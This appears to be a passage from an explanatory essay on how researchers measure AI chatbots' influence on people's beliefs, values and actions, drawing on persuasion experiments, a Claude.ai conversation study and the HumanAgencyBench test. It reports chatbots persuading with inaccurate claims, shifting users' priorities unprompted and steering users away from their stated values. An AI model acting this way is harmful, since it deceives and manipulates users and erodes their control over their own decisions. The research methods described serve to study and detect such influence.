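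Most of the effect of a single conversation fades, but a shaper may repeat it. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone 12 points and 40% of any accumulated shift survives to the next month. The shift just after each conversation would level off at 12/(1 − 0.4) = 20 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which one-off experiments can't test. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a design better suited to testing this. The researchers randomly varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it sought a relationship with the user, then tracked users' preferences over 20 daily sessions.

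Even a short-lived change in what people value matters if they make a decision before it fades. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 American adults worked through decisions, some with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner". Those who talked to a chatbot gave more priority to values with a personal focus, although the chatbots' instructions didn't mention values. The shift had receded by the next task, whereas *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reported longer-lasting changes in moral judgment. A researcher who measures only once could easily miss a short-lived change or overestimate how long it lasts.

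### Beliefs, attitudes and wants

Most of these experiments measured agreement with a statement, which is not quite the same as wanting something. Rosa might *believe* that concerts lose money. She might express an *attitude* by rating her agreement with "the square should host more markets" at 80 out of 100. She *wants* the event she would pick if the choice were hers. The newsletter could change any one of these without changing the others, so she might come to believe that concerts lose money and still want one.

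Much of the chatbots' influence on attitudes seems to come from changing people's beliefs. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the more factual claims a persuader made, the more people's attitudes moved, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up. A useful follow-up would be to correct the false claims and see whether attitudes returned to where they started. If they did, the conversation had changed what people thought would happen rather than what they cared about.

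Behaviour seems to be better evidence of what people want than stated attitudes, because people have to give something up to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The chatbots mainly changed the attitudes of people who didn't yet support the petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who already did.

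Those existing supporters had apparently wanted the petition to succeed before the conversation, and the chatbot got them to act on that desire. It would be a mistake to count their signatures as evidence that the chatbot changed what they wanted. If anything, a chatbot that reminded Rosa to file the request she had been meaning to file would increase her control over the square.

Gifts of money are hard to interpret for the same reason. AI systems persuaded people to give Save the Children an average of 14.7 pence more from a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The first gift may have reflected a brief change in what people wanted, or an old wish to help that the conversation brought to mind.

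All these participants had agreed to take part in paid studies. Outside a study, many people would close the window long before the ninth minute.

### Judging conversations for lost control

Experiments like these need a control group, which a company studying its chatbot's ordinary conversations usually doesn't have. Some researchers instead read the conversations, or have a language model read them, and judge whether the user is losing control.

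In their study of Claude.ai conversations, Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't match those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could mislead this person about which species live there, pressure them into ranking the economy above the environment, or draft a public comment that doesn't say what they think.

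Sharma and colleagues use a person's authentic values as the baseline, rather than an earlier or uninfluenced preference. They describe these values as deep principles that each person must discover for themselves. Conversations rarely reveal them, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

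More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a judge who always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. Anthropic's models were also judging conversations with Anthropic's models, but the researchers published their instructions so that others could repeat the exercise.

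For value judgments, the rating depends heavily on how much users ask the chatbot to make moral judgments for them. Someone who keeps asking whether their partner is a bad person can get a high rating even if they privately ignore every answer. A user whose values the chatbot gradually steered might be rated only "mild" if they never asked it for a verdict. Neither rating is based on comparing the user's values before and after they used the chatbot.

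Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and people whose actions didn't fit their values in 0.018%. The second group included users who sent a message the chatbot had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The study found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, but its method relied on users saying in the same conversation that something had gone wrong. Mele's Sally would not have said this, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence about how often values change. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably underestimates.

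*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of hidden values by using simulated users. It has 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. In the "Avoid Value Manipulation" test, a simulated user states an odd value, perhaps a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between that value and an ordinary benefit such as money. A chatbot scores well if it helps the user act on the odd value, and badly if it steers them towards the ordinary benefit.

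OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated the messages, and its o3 model scored the replies. Across 25 models, the average score on this test was 42.1%. Anthropic's models averaged 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, although they scored highest over the six behaviours together. 468 crowdworkers also rated a sample of replies from across all the tests. o3's scores agreed moderately well with the crowdworkers' average ratings, and better than individual crowdworkers' ratings agreed with each other.

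The baseline preference in this test is whatever the user says at the start. That makes scoring easy, but it treats the stated value as the user's own, wherever it came from. Suppose Rosa read the mayor's newsletter one morning and then told a chatbot that she cared only about markets. A chatbot that made the case for concerts could lose points for manipulation, and so could an honest adviser who pointed out how much money the palindrome would cost.

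Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values to keep political and religious disputes out of the test, and they warn developers against using the scores as targets. The test measures how a chatbot replies to a single message. No real user reads the reply, so the test can't show whether anyone's values would change. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* shifted people's priorities without being instructed to, and a judge looking for obvious steering might have passed them.

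### Randomising the outcome as well

Researchers can study control as well as influence by running two lotteries. One decides who is exposed to the shaper, and the other decides whether the outcome depends on what people ask for. Running both across many towns like Rosa's produces four groups. In the "obeyed" groups, the office follows nine requests in ten, and in the "ignored" groups, it always holds a market.

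| Group | Residents who request a market | Towns that hold a market | Residents who get what they request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newsletter, obeyed (case 1) | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| No newsletter, ignored (case 2) | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Newsletter, ignored (case 3) | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Newsletter, obeyed (case 4) | 98% | 88.4% | 90% |

The newsletter raises requests for markets by 48 points whether or not the office obeys them. Its effect on the events is 38.4 points in groups whose requests the office obeys and zero in groups whose requests it ignores. The 38.4 points come from multiplying the newsletter's effect on what residents want (0.48) by how much the event depends on those wants (0.8). This product measures how much the mayor controls the square *through* the residents.

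Few researchers could take control of the squares in several hundred towns, so a practical version might let each participant choose which of two charities receives £10, after some of them have read an appeal for one of the two. Real effects are also likely to be smaller than the newsletter's. If the appeal changed choices by 6.5 points, like the first legislator's letter, it would change where the money went by only 5.2 points in the obeyed groups. Each obeyed group would need about 1,450 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

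The researchers should tell participants in advance that some choices won't count, but not whose, because people who knew their choice would be ignored might not bother to report it truthfully. The researchers should also ask some participants in private what they want, in case the appeal has changed only what people are willing to say.

The same approach can expose the coin-tossing mayors of case 5, whose residents always get what they want. A second lottery would select half of those towns and stop the persuasion there, while the mayors kept choosing events by coin toss. Residents of the selected towns would then get what they wanted only half the time. If the mayors had been following residents' requests, stopping the persuasion would not have made residents less likely to get what they wanted.

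Case 6, in which the mayor talks Rosa out of wanting a concert before she files, is harder to detect because on the day she files it looks like case 4 with a slightly more effective newsletter. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask residents every few days what they wanted, and give a random half of them a good argument for concerts after the newsletter arrived. Residents convinced by the argument would go on to request a concert in case 4, but in case 6 they would want one for only a few days before the mayor called and talked them out of it.

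None of this distinguishes the mayor from a truthful friend who convinces just as many people. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to randomise the content, for instance by sending some residents only the newsletter's accurate statements, with nothing relevant left out. If that version moved requests by 10 points instead of 48, most of the mayor's influence would have come from something other than the truth about markets.
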